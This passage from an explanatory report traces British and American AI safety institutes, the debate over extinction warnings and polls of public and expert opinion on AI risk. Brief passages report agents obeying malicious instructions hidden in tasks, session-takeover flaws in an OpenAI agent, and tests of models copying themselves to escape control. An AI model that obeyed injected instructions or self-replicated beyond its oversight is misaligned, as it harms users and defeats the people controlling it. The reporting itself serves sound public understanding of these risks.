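A week later Sunak held a summit at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, intentional or not. According to the UK government, Hogarth's researchers planned ten-minute demonstrations of misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The countries also agreed to commission a survey of the science led by Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

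On 2 November, the summit's last day, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would test new models before and after release. Companies cooperated with the institute, but it could not compel them to, and it was not responsible for deciding whether they should release a model.

Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state, addressed the old objection that AI risk is science fiction in her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). She acknowledged that some of the risks were contentious, and quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." She wanted the institute to move the argument from speculation towards experiment. Britain now had, for AI, the kind of institution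 that Nordmann and Rip had found missing.

The government promised to keep funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until 2030, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. By 2025 the institute reported a budget of about £66 million a year and had more than 100 technical staff.

### Why the American work went to NIST

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. On 1 November, Vice President Harris announced in London that the Commerce Department would set up a US AI Safety Institute within NIST, the department's measurement laboratory.

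A president can give work to an existing agency by executive order, but he needs Congress to create a new regulator, and Schumer was still holding meetings on AI legislation. NIST was available. It had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, and companies were used to helping it write standards. NIST cannot fine anyone or block a product, which made companies more willing to cooperate but also made it easier for them to stop.

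The executive order gave the Commerce Department, not the new institute, some power to compel developers. Biden used a Korean War law on industrial production to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute remained, but its work depended entirely on voluntary agreements.

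It also started with much less money than its British counterpart. In March 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for it, less than a tenth of the British taskforce's initial £100 million, though the British sum was not for a single year. Congress did not dedicate a larger sum to it before the end of 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became the institute's first director in February 2024. Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, became the institute's chief technology officer, and five more senior staff followed in April.

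### The quarrel over effective altruists

One of those five was Christiano. In March 2024 the technology site VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They feared that his links to the effective altruism movement would damage NIST's reputation for objectivity. Christiano had publicly put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent.

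In December 2023, leaders of the House science committee from both parties had raised a related complaint in a letter to NIST, which planned to give outside groups research money for the new institute. They wrote after learning that the recipients might include RAND, which had received money from a foundation with ties to effective altruism. They asked how NIST would choose recipients, and they thought that much AI safety research cited itself and had not faced enough criticism from other specialists.

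A standards body needs to appear neutral, because companies accept its measurements only if they think it has no stake in the result. Someone who has publicly given high odds of disaster may seem to have decided in advance what his tests will find. But Christiano had also helped invent the method of training models on human feedback that made chatbots usable, and very few people understood both the models and their dangers as well as he did. The agency would also have had trouble finding anyone who had studied catastrophic risk without forming an opinion on it.

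The Commerce Department appointed him anyway. Because the objectors stayed anonymous, outsiders cannot tell how many there were or whether they doubted the risk, the movement, or how managers had made the choice. The dispute suggests that creating an office to deal with the risk did not remove the suspicion around it, and that some of this suspicion now extended to the people working on it.

### The Senate discusses doomsday

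On 6 December 2023 Schumer held a closed meeting called "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" for senators and outside experts. The experts included Andrew Ng, who had made his joke about Mars eight years earlier, and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked.

Hodan Omaar attended the forum for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she argued that phrases such as Hogarth's "God-like AI" are storytelling rather than descriptions of facts. She compared the fear of AI with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. People raised that fear so often that the laboratory addresses it on its website, but no such black hole formed.

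The comparison is limited because advanced AI has no natural precedent. Physicists could reassure people about the collider because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with even greater energy for billions of years. Omaar did not conclude that officials should ignore the danger. Since experts disagreed and politicians could not tell who was right, she suggested an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life. It would define human-level AI, develop tests for it, and plan what to do if somebody built it. Her proposal resembled the White House's 2016 recommendation to watch for milestones, but added a plan for responding to them.

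In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a "roadmap" that called for $32 billion a year for civilian AI research and left most questions about severe risks to Senate committees. Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models by the end of 2025.

### Was extinction talk an industry strategy?

On the day the extinction statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy by AI companies. The suspicion is reasonable, because executives rarely warn that their own product might kill everyone and then go on building it.

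Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes the fullest case that AI executives drew attention to enormous future dangers so that discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms would look small. He wrote it for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decisions. He considers the tactic new, and contrasts it with that of tobacco companies in the 1950s, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that it also let the executives present themselves as the only people able to control what they had made, and notes that none of those who called for a pause in March 2023 paused. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had agreed to in the United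 States.

Some of the companies' behaviour fits the view that they prefer rules for hypothetical future models, because supporting those costs them less than obeying rules for the products they already sell. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that government regulation would be critical. According to Roll Call, about a week later he complained about the European Union's draft AI Act, which covered many present harms, and said that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply.

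Kayser-Bril gets some of the history wrong. He says that American government documents from around 2016 never listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI, but a 2016 White House report discussed human extinction. The British government promised in 2021 to study loss of control. He also attributes the May 2023 statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it but did not publish it. He offers no document showing that companies planned the strategy, and thinks it more likely that each executive saw that the story was useful.

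Many signatories of the warning had no product to sell, including professors of computer science, climate and pandemics, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Hinton had just left Google to speak freely. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Academics have interests too, such as grants and attention, but these are hard to compare with a company's interest in avoiding regulation.

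The companies also disagreed with one another. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety helped draft a California bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers test their largest models and held them liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. This weakens the claim that the companies talked about extinction to escape regulation, because that talk had led to a bill that several of them then had to fight.

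Even if the warnings were sincere, they may still have helped the companies. People were already arguing bitterly over whether they did. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe caricatures of two camps. One accuses the other of hijacking the conversation and distracting regulators and funders from discrimination and other existing harms. The other replies that working only on those harms may be like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. Bristow and colleagues found that people in both groups want stronger rules and mostly distrust technology companies. They list whether companies gain from talk of extinction as a point of disagreement.

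Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, frequent comparisons of machines with people, and little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They argue that such speculation makes it harder to regulate the harms AI already causes. Their search dates from September 2024 and excludes preprints and company research, where much of the technical work appears, so the review is a better guide to the weaknesses of the academic literature than to the evidence for the risk. They also write that Vice President JD Vance's ties to technology investors helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, but his best-known speech on AI is evidence against this.

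### The new names

At an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than AI safety, the subject of the summit two years before. He said nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

Three days later, at a security conference in Munich, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed his institute the AI Security Institute. *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, an article in the trade magazine *Computing*, presented the change as Britain following the American lead. The timing fits, but Kyle also announced a new team and new partners, which officials had presumably been arranging for more than three days. Kyle (2025) explained to Parliament that the new name better matched the institute's work and what the public expected of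 it, and that AI systems had been getting steadily better at tasks relevant to national security.

The table compares the 2023 policy paper with the announcement in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* and Kyle's letter.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | AI Security Institute, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Minimise surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid progress | Gather evidence on the most serious risks to help keep the country safe |
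| Weapons and cyberattacks | Part of one of four areas for testing | First in the list of priorities |
| Other crime | Brief mention under misuse | New team with the Home Office, covering fraud and child sexual abuse images |
| Bias and other harm to society | One of four areas for testing | No work on bias or freedom of speech; the ministry handles bias elsewhere |
| Loss of control | One of four areas for testing | Missing from the announcement; Kyle's letter keeps risks "from the models themselves" |
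| Defence and intelligence | Source of expert advice | Closer partnership, including the defence ministry's laboratory |
| Powers | None to regulate or block a release | No change |

The meaning of "security" had also changed since the 2023 paper, which used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from thieves and hackers. In 2025 it meant protecting Britain from what people might do with AI, and possibly from AI itself. This broader meaning could include loss of control over AI without ministers having to talk about it.

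Bias was the clearest loss from the institute's scope. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* objected that the government had explicitly excluded it and might leave a whole range of harms unaddressed. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* warned that the most advanced models were themselves a security risk when armed forces used them, because attackers could exploit their flaws. People who feared that catastrophic risk would push present harms aside had a point about bias. But in the announcement, ministers replaced it with weapons, hackers and criminals, which voters already expect a government to deal with, rather than with extinction.

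The American change went further. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had told its research partners to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and had made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the announcement he gave the centre several national security tasks, and complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

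| Subject | US AISI, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Develop standards and tests for safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Act as industry's main contact in government for testing and research |
| Risks | Emerging risks and known effects of AI in general | "Demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples |
| AI-generated content | Standards for identifying it | Not listed |
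| Foreign AI | Not a founding task | Check rivals' systems for hidden access and covert influence |
| Work abroad | Build a network of safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome" foreign rules on American technology |
| Powers | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |

A British official could still cite Kyle's letter to justify research on loss of control, but an American official could justify it only if her superiors accepted the risk as demonstrable.

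### What carried on

Kyle said that the British institute's work "won't change", which was hard to reconcile with dropping bias but otherwise fairly accurate. Hogarth stayed on as chair and said the focus had been on security from the start. In July 2025, under its new security name, the institute launched a £15 million international fund for alignment research, which addresses loss of control by trying to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. By 2026 the institute had moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* described the mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and did not limit those risks to crime or weapons.

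The American centre kept the testing agreements that its predecessor had signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. During 2025 its staff found two flaws in an OpenAI agent that could have let an attacker take over the agent's computer session, and OpenAI fixed them. In September the centre published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The old safety institute might have run the same tests, but comparing Chinese models with American ones suited the new mandate.

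The British institute kept measuring the abilities an AI system would need to escape control. It ran simplified tests of the steps a model would need to take to copy itself to other machines, and in December 2025 it reported that the best models' success rate had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent.

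## What surveys and experiments show about alarming messages

When Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, he told Parliament that "security" matched what the public expected of it. But the public had not dismissed more alarming descriptions of AI. In an American poll in April 2023, only one person in ten said that AI could not possibly end the human race, while nearly half were concerned that it would. 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice to people who want to reduce such risks, called the level of concern "surprisingly high" in its article *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*. If officials also underestimated this concern, some may have avoided the subject for fear of ridicule they would not have faced.

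### How absurd the public finds it

Since 2016 the polling company YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing robots or AI rose from 5 per cent in 2016 to 7 per cent in February 2022 and 17 per cent in 2023, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). No other cause gained support between the last two surveys, although nuclear war (55 per cent), climate change (38) and pandemics (29) stayed well ahead. About one in ten people thought human extinction likely in their lifetime, the same as the year before.

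YouGov also asked whether the government should have contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. In 2016, when the White House was advising officials that fears of superintelligence should hardly affect policy, 27 per cent of Britons said yes. The figure rose to 44 per cent in 2022 and 64 per cent in 2023, just above the 62 per cent who wanted plans for meteorites. However, respondents can ask for a plan without giving anything up, and 72 per cent wanted one for the bees dying out when YouGov asked in 2022.

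The American figures come from two polls that YouGov ran in April 2023. The first asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. But an earlier question had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened them. YouGov therefore asked another 1,000 people without first mentioning those risks. This second poll listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. Again, 46 per cent were concerned.

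Other answers in the second poll suggest that people readily say they are concerned. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. Before the pollsters named any cause, 43 per cent were concerned about the end of the human race. When asked about nuclear weapons causing it, 66 per cent were concerned. Anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end the human race must also fear its end, so naming a cause seems to make people report more concern. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, as a commenter objected in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may still call herself very concerned because it would be so terrible.

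People who often used AI tools were more likely to fear that AI would end humanity (63 per cent) than people who never used them (37 per cent), so unfamiliarity with the technology does not explain the fear. Age may explain some of the difference, since adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65.

By September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 11 per cent were not concerned at all. The increase from YouGov's 46 per cent does not reliably measure how much opinion changed, because Quinnipiac telephones random numbers while YouGov questions volunteers online. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to agree with than that AI "will cause the end"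 of the human race. Concern may not have risen steadily, since New Humanist reports that YouGov found only 39 per cent of Americans concerned in 2024.

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, a milder question that is a better guide to the trend. The share who said yes was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 in 2022, 52 in 2023, 51 in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 52 in 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Nearly all of the increase came within about a year of ChatGPT's release. Quinnipiac likewise found little change between March and September 2026 in the share of Americans who expected AI to do them more harm than good, although the public had heard warnings about rogue AI agents in between.

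*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by the research site Our World in Data, compares five American surveys. All of them found more negative views of AI than positive ones, but the proportions depended on which answers people could choose. When Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, 37 per cent did so, and 9 per cent were mainly excited. Roser excluded polls of people who sign up online to answer questions, because they can be badly wrong. One such poll suggested that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3 per cent when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel.

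The warning matters most for extreme answers. In September 2026 the research firm Public First asked 2,064 Americans online, on behalf of Politico, how great a risk AI posed to humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The 17 per cent figure may well be too high, but the pattern was similar in all six countries that Public First surveyed, including Britain. The Ukrainian site IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 55 and 65 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, and between 22 and 33 per cent saw a very low risk or none.

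In a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27 per cent said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their top two issues. Jain (2026) reported the survey in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* for The Argument, which had commissioned it. A voter can care about AI and still put health care and the cost of living first, so the title's "don't care" is too strong. But a legislator deciding what to work on has more reason to consider how many voters prioritise AI than how many think it is likely to cause extinction.

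People also mention other dangers first when they explain their concerns in their own words. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57 per cent of adults rated AI's risks to society as high. When Pew asked this group why, the most common reason, given by 27 per cent, was that AI would weaken human abilities and relationships. Seventeen per cent of the group, or about one in ten of all adults, mentioned people's ability to control AI.

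| Source | Who answered | What they had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Britons, 2023 | Choose up to three likely causes of extinction | 17% chose robots or AI |
| YouGov | Americans, April 2023 | Say how concerned they were that AI would end the human race | 46% at least somewhat concerned |
| Pew Research Center | Americans, 2025 | Explain why they rated AI's risks as high | About 10% of all adults mentioned control |
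| Jain | American voters, May–June 2026 | Say whether AI was likely to cause extinction | 27% said it was |
| Jain | The same voters | Name their top two issues | 6% named AI |
| The Blaze | Americans, September 2026 | Rate the risk that AI would destroy humanity | 63% said moderate or higher |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Americans, September 2026 | Say how concerned they were that AI could threaten human survival | 73% at least somewhat concerned |

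Films may even have helped some people take the danger seriously. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that he worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots try to wipe out humanity, and said that people relate to it. He was commenting on a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

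This evidence does not rule out a giggle factor inside government. People answer pollsters in private, with nothing to lose, but the officials Nathan and Hyams heard about had to use phrases such as "global catastrophic risk" in front of senior colleagues, who might think less of them for it.

### Experts, local officials and the public

In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72 per cent of American voters wanted to slow down the development of AI and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. YouGov questioned only the public, but Jack Clark of Anthropic thought the poll showed elite and popular opinion diverging, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

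Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 120 AI researchers and 400 registered American voters how likely and how damaging 18 possible harms would be, from biased algorithms to the collapse of civilisation. Both groups thought existential disasters were much less likely than economic or ethical harms, such as lost privacy, but would do much more damage. Voters rated the harms overall as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and they also thought existential disasters were more likely. They were particularly worried about misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons, and were keener than the researchers to slow AI down.

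Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say which group was right. Researchers may play down dangers that their own work creates, and voters may react to emotive subjects such as terrorism. The sample of researchers is weak. The team emailed 8,000 people who had published at leading conferences, and only 1.5 per cent agreed to take part, for a $50 gift card. If people who worry about AI are more likely to answer the email, the real gap between researchers and voters is wider than the team measured. The Transformative Futures Institute, a non-profit where several members of the team worked, paid for the study.

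Direct estimates of probability show a similar gap. New Humanist cites a 2023 survey in which AI specialists gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that superintelligence, if built, would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity within 100 years. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that the American public's median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15 per cent. But the most common answer was about 1 per cent, so the public was divided. Many people also find small probabilities hard to estimate.

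A survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by University College London (UCL) seems at first to contradict the 5 per cent. Researchers in over 90 countries answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam and her colleagues sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use came up in 10.6 per cent of them, other misuse in 9.9, misinformation in 8.8 and jobs in 7.1. Existential risk came up in only 3.4 per cent, less often than complaints about hype, at 5.1 per cent.

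The two results are compatible because people can take a danger seriously even if it isn't their biggest worry. Suppose 1,000 researchers all think that AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 90 per cent chance of flooding the world with misinformation. Their median estimate for extinction is 5 per cent, but if they all worry most about the likelier harm, none of them will name extinction. If instead 34 of them were sure that AI will kill everyone and the rest were sure it won't, 3.4 per cent would name extinction, but the median estimate would be zero. Answers to an open question also depend on what comes to mind, whereas a question about the probability of extinction makes everyone consider it.

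Karanam calls her results a "clear corrective" to media hype. They show that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but not how likely those researchers think it is. Some gave closely related answers, with 4 per cent mentioning aligning or controlling AI and 1 per cent mentioning people losing their agency to it. Since one answer could count under several headings, these two groups and the researchers who mentioned extinction together make up at most 8.4 per cent. A few researchers brought up science fiction to reject it. One wrote of fearing people's use of much "more 'stupid' AI" rather than a rogue superintelligence like Skynet, the villain of the *Terminator* films.

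Officials are harder to survey than voters, and the best figures concern local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in May and June 2023. In 2022, 37 per cent of the officials expected AI's overall effect by the end of the century to be positive and 35 per cent expected it to be negative. A year later, 22 per cent expected a positive effect and 55 per cent a negative one.

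Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. It grew most among Republicans, from 43 to 68 per cent, while among Democrats it rose from 75 to 84 per cent. Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other influences, but the timing suggests that ChatGPT contributed substantially to the rise.

The local officials mostly expected familiar harms, such as more surveillance (83 per cent) and misinformation (69 per cent). When asked how AI would affect the chance of a war between great powers, about a quarter said they did not know. They had become much more worried about AI within a year, but 57 per cent still thought it unlikely that they would have to make decisions about it in the next few years, and more than half felt too poorly informed to do so. Federal officials and members of Congress may differ, since they have larger staffs and hear from lobbyists and security agencies.

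### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

People who say that warnings of extinction distract from present harms have a serious case. Attention is scarce, as Nordmann argued, and a minister who spends a summit discussing the end of humanity is not attending to people who lost a loan or a job because of a faulty program. Discrimination in hiring can always look minor compared with eight billion deaths, however many people it affects, and Kayser-Bril argued that this suits AI companies. The people harmed by present systems often have too little influence to win the attention back.

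Part of this argument is that stories about catastrophe make present harms look small. If so, people who have just read such stories should worry less about those harms than people who have not. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments, published in April 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about present dangers, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI.

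The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of one, but people still took present harms seriously. They remained much more worried about biased decisions and lost jobs than about catastrophe. Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

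This is good evidence that individuals do not have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers, but it is much weaker evidence about governments, whose money and time are limited. A department that spends a million pounds on one danger cannot spend it on another, and a committee that holds a hearing on extinction has one day fewer for hearings on bias. The experiments also left out the step at which distraction seems most likely. Hoes and Gilardi chose what each participant read, whereas outside an experiment, an editor may run a story about extinction instead of one about discrimination. Participants also read only a few headlines, which cannot reproduce years of coverage.

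Testing the claim about governments would require comparing budgets, staff and hearings before and after extinction became a common subject. The British institute's decision to drop bias as a subject in 2025 is weak evidence either way, since extinction did not take its place. Among voters, everyday problems seem to crowd out extinction more than the reverse. In The Argument's poll, most of those who said AI was likely to end humanity still put other issues first.

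### Testing the message

In its second American poll of April 2023, YouGov randomly split respondents into three groups and asked them all whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In the group that read only the question, 57 per cent supported a pause. Support was 61 per cent in the group that first read about the open letter and its fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 60 per cent in the group that also read that critics thought the letter exaggerated. With only about 330 people in each group, differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the alarming wording may have had a small effect or none.

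Future of Life Institute (2025), a survey published by the charity behind that open letter, asked Americans to judge reasons for and against developing expert-level or superhuman AI. Majorities thought the benefits were good reasons to develop it and the risks were good reasons not to. People who knew more about AI were more likely to accept the risks as good reasons. But these ratings don't show which reasons would change people's minds, so advocates can't use them to choose an argument. Half of the respondents thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it "without proper safeguards", a condition that makes it easier to agree.

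Most other polls compare how much people worry about different things but do not measure persuasion. YouGov found that 41 per cent of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 79 per cent were concerned about its effects on children's development and 84 per cent about misinformation. Far more people also worry about jobs than about extinction. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* describes a King's College London survey in which 57 per cent of people in Britain expected widespread unemployment.

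These comparisons seem to favour campaigning about jobs or children, but the wording matters here too. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control, roughly as many as said so about protecting workers. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, a common argument in Washington that Republicans gave more weight than Democrats did. So loss of control can rank alongside jobs when pollsters describe it as something to prevent and do not mention extinction.

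Warnings about misuse may also worry more people than warnings about AI acting by itself. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. An official who prefers to talk about hackers and terrorists is therefore addressing the majority's greater worry. But people who chose misuse did not necessarily dismiss the other danger. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in the same month that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

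Some of these polls come from groups with a stake in the answer, such as the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Their wording is worth checking, but pollsters with no such aim have found similar attitudes. The AI Policy Institute found in 2023 that 72 per cent favoured slowing down AI development, and in 2026, 64 per cent told the Associated Press that AI was developing too fast.

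Alarming messages may affect behaviour as well as opinions. In an Opinium poll reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four Britons said in September 2026 that warnings about a threat to humanity had led them to use AI less or stop using it. Most of them said they had only cut down, and people do not always accurately report their habits or the reasons for them.

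Who gives the warning probably matters too. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, some of whom had been giving the loudest warnings. Their employees may be more convincing. Public First found that 49 per cent of people it polled in France thought laboratory staff who warn of extinction sincerely believed in the danger, according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*. A quarter thought the warnings were a marketing ploy to make the companies' products look powerful.

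## How advocates have described the risk to legislators

Advocates who want a law or a new government office have described AI risk to legislators in two ways. Some use terms officials already know, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and product testing, much like the interviewee who preferred to speak of "tail end risk mitigation". Others say plainly that AI could wipe out humanity, and cite scientists and executives who have said the same.

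### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The Federation of American Scientists briefing carefully rewords AI risk for legislators. It accompanies a longer report by the federation and the Future of Life Institute, but does not use the word "extinction".

The federation borrows a method that national security analysts apply to many dangers, in which risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat means who might act, with what intentions and abilities. Vulnerability means where a system could fail or be misused, including weaknesses in the institutions that run it. Consequence means how large, lasting and widespread the harm would be.

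The briefing's main example is a cyberattack. AI tools speed up the stages of an attack, from scouting the target to writing code that exploits a flaw. This increases the threat because people who already want to do harm can do more of it with less skill. The vulnerabilities are complicated software and staff who can fall for a well-aimed message. The consequence is that even a small breach can spread through connected systems and disrupt essential services. During an international crisis, it might also lead one government to misread another's intentions.

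Officials can work on each part separately, by tracking attackers, repairing software or preparing for breakdowns, and they can do so without agreeing about AI. The briefing describes three camps, which would respond differently to the same cyberattack. People who think AI is mostly hype would call the danger overrated. People who think it is a powerful but "normal" technology that institutions will absorb over decades would trust defences to spread in time. People who expect superintelligence would demand drastic regulation soon.

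The federation's recommendations are meant to make sense to all three. They include better testing, faster use of AI for defence, and plans for recovering from failures. The federation also recommends tracking a few warning signs, such as how long AI systems can work alone and how much AI research they do, and deciding in advance how to respond to them.

The briefing also suggests that legislators ask anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind about the risk, and whether they expect that evidence to arrive before it is too late to act. These questions are equally hard for advocates who treat every new event as confirmation and sceptics who want to wait for proof.

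Loss of control fits the method less well. The briefing's definition of threat covers actors "from governments to terrorist groups", but there may be no human attacker when an AI system acts by itself. The federation partly deals with this by telling legislators to ask whether the actor they should worry about is a person, people working with AI, or an autonomous system. Consequence is harder to adapt, because a city can prepare to restore its electricity but can't prepare to recover from extinction. A legislator who follows the framework will probably do most about the dangers it fits best.

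### Meetings with congressional staff in 2023

Akash Wasil held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. He was working with the Center for AI Safety and had helped draft its extinction statement. He later described the meetings in a written conversation, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (Akash and hath). Before the meetings, he consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI policy. Several encouraged him, but a fairly prominent one told him not to go.

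Wasil emailed aides who handled technology policy and was impressed by how many replied. Most of those he met were junior or mid-level. He told them that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI, outlined some ideas for regulation, and cited the extinction statement once it was published. Then he took questions, which were often about deepfakes or how to regulate AI without losing to China.

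Wasil had expected aides to say that extinction sounded like science fiction, but most had no strong opinion. They had many other priorities and wanted someone to explain what a language model was. Some said they were worried about extinction and glad that someone else was working on it. Wasil noticed that they could believe in the danger without concluding that they should do anything about it.

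About one office in ten was considering introducing legislation or playing a major part in someone else's. Wasil counted roughly four aides (three Democrats and one Republican) who cared a lot about extinction and could help move a bill. Many others asked whether he had a draft bill, but he did not have one.

These meetings are weak evidence of how aides respond to plain speech, because Wasil mostly avoided it. He listed loss of control and superintelligence among other dangers and rarely stressed them, which he later regretted. He also warned that aides are supposed to be kind to visitors, so he gave more weight to what they did afterwards. Some sent him their offices' draft work, and a few introduced him to a total of two members of Congress.

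A reader who had tried similar work in 2018 objected that Wasil had not mentioned committees or their chairs. The reader argued that members with little power are the easiest to meet, and that their staff are good at making visitors feel heard. Wasil agreed that committees were extremely important. One committee chair could matter more than dozens of friendly aides if Baumgartner and Jones are right about how specialists divide up policy.

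### How ControlAI briefs a parliamentarian

The group ControlAI campaigns to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Its adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. One in three then publicly supported the group's campaign, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025).

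ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez at first looked for members interested in AI, but that was slow, so she began writing to others and kept writing until they answered. Most of those she met had used ChatGPT for simple tasks and knew little else about AI. Briefings took about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attended.

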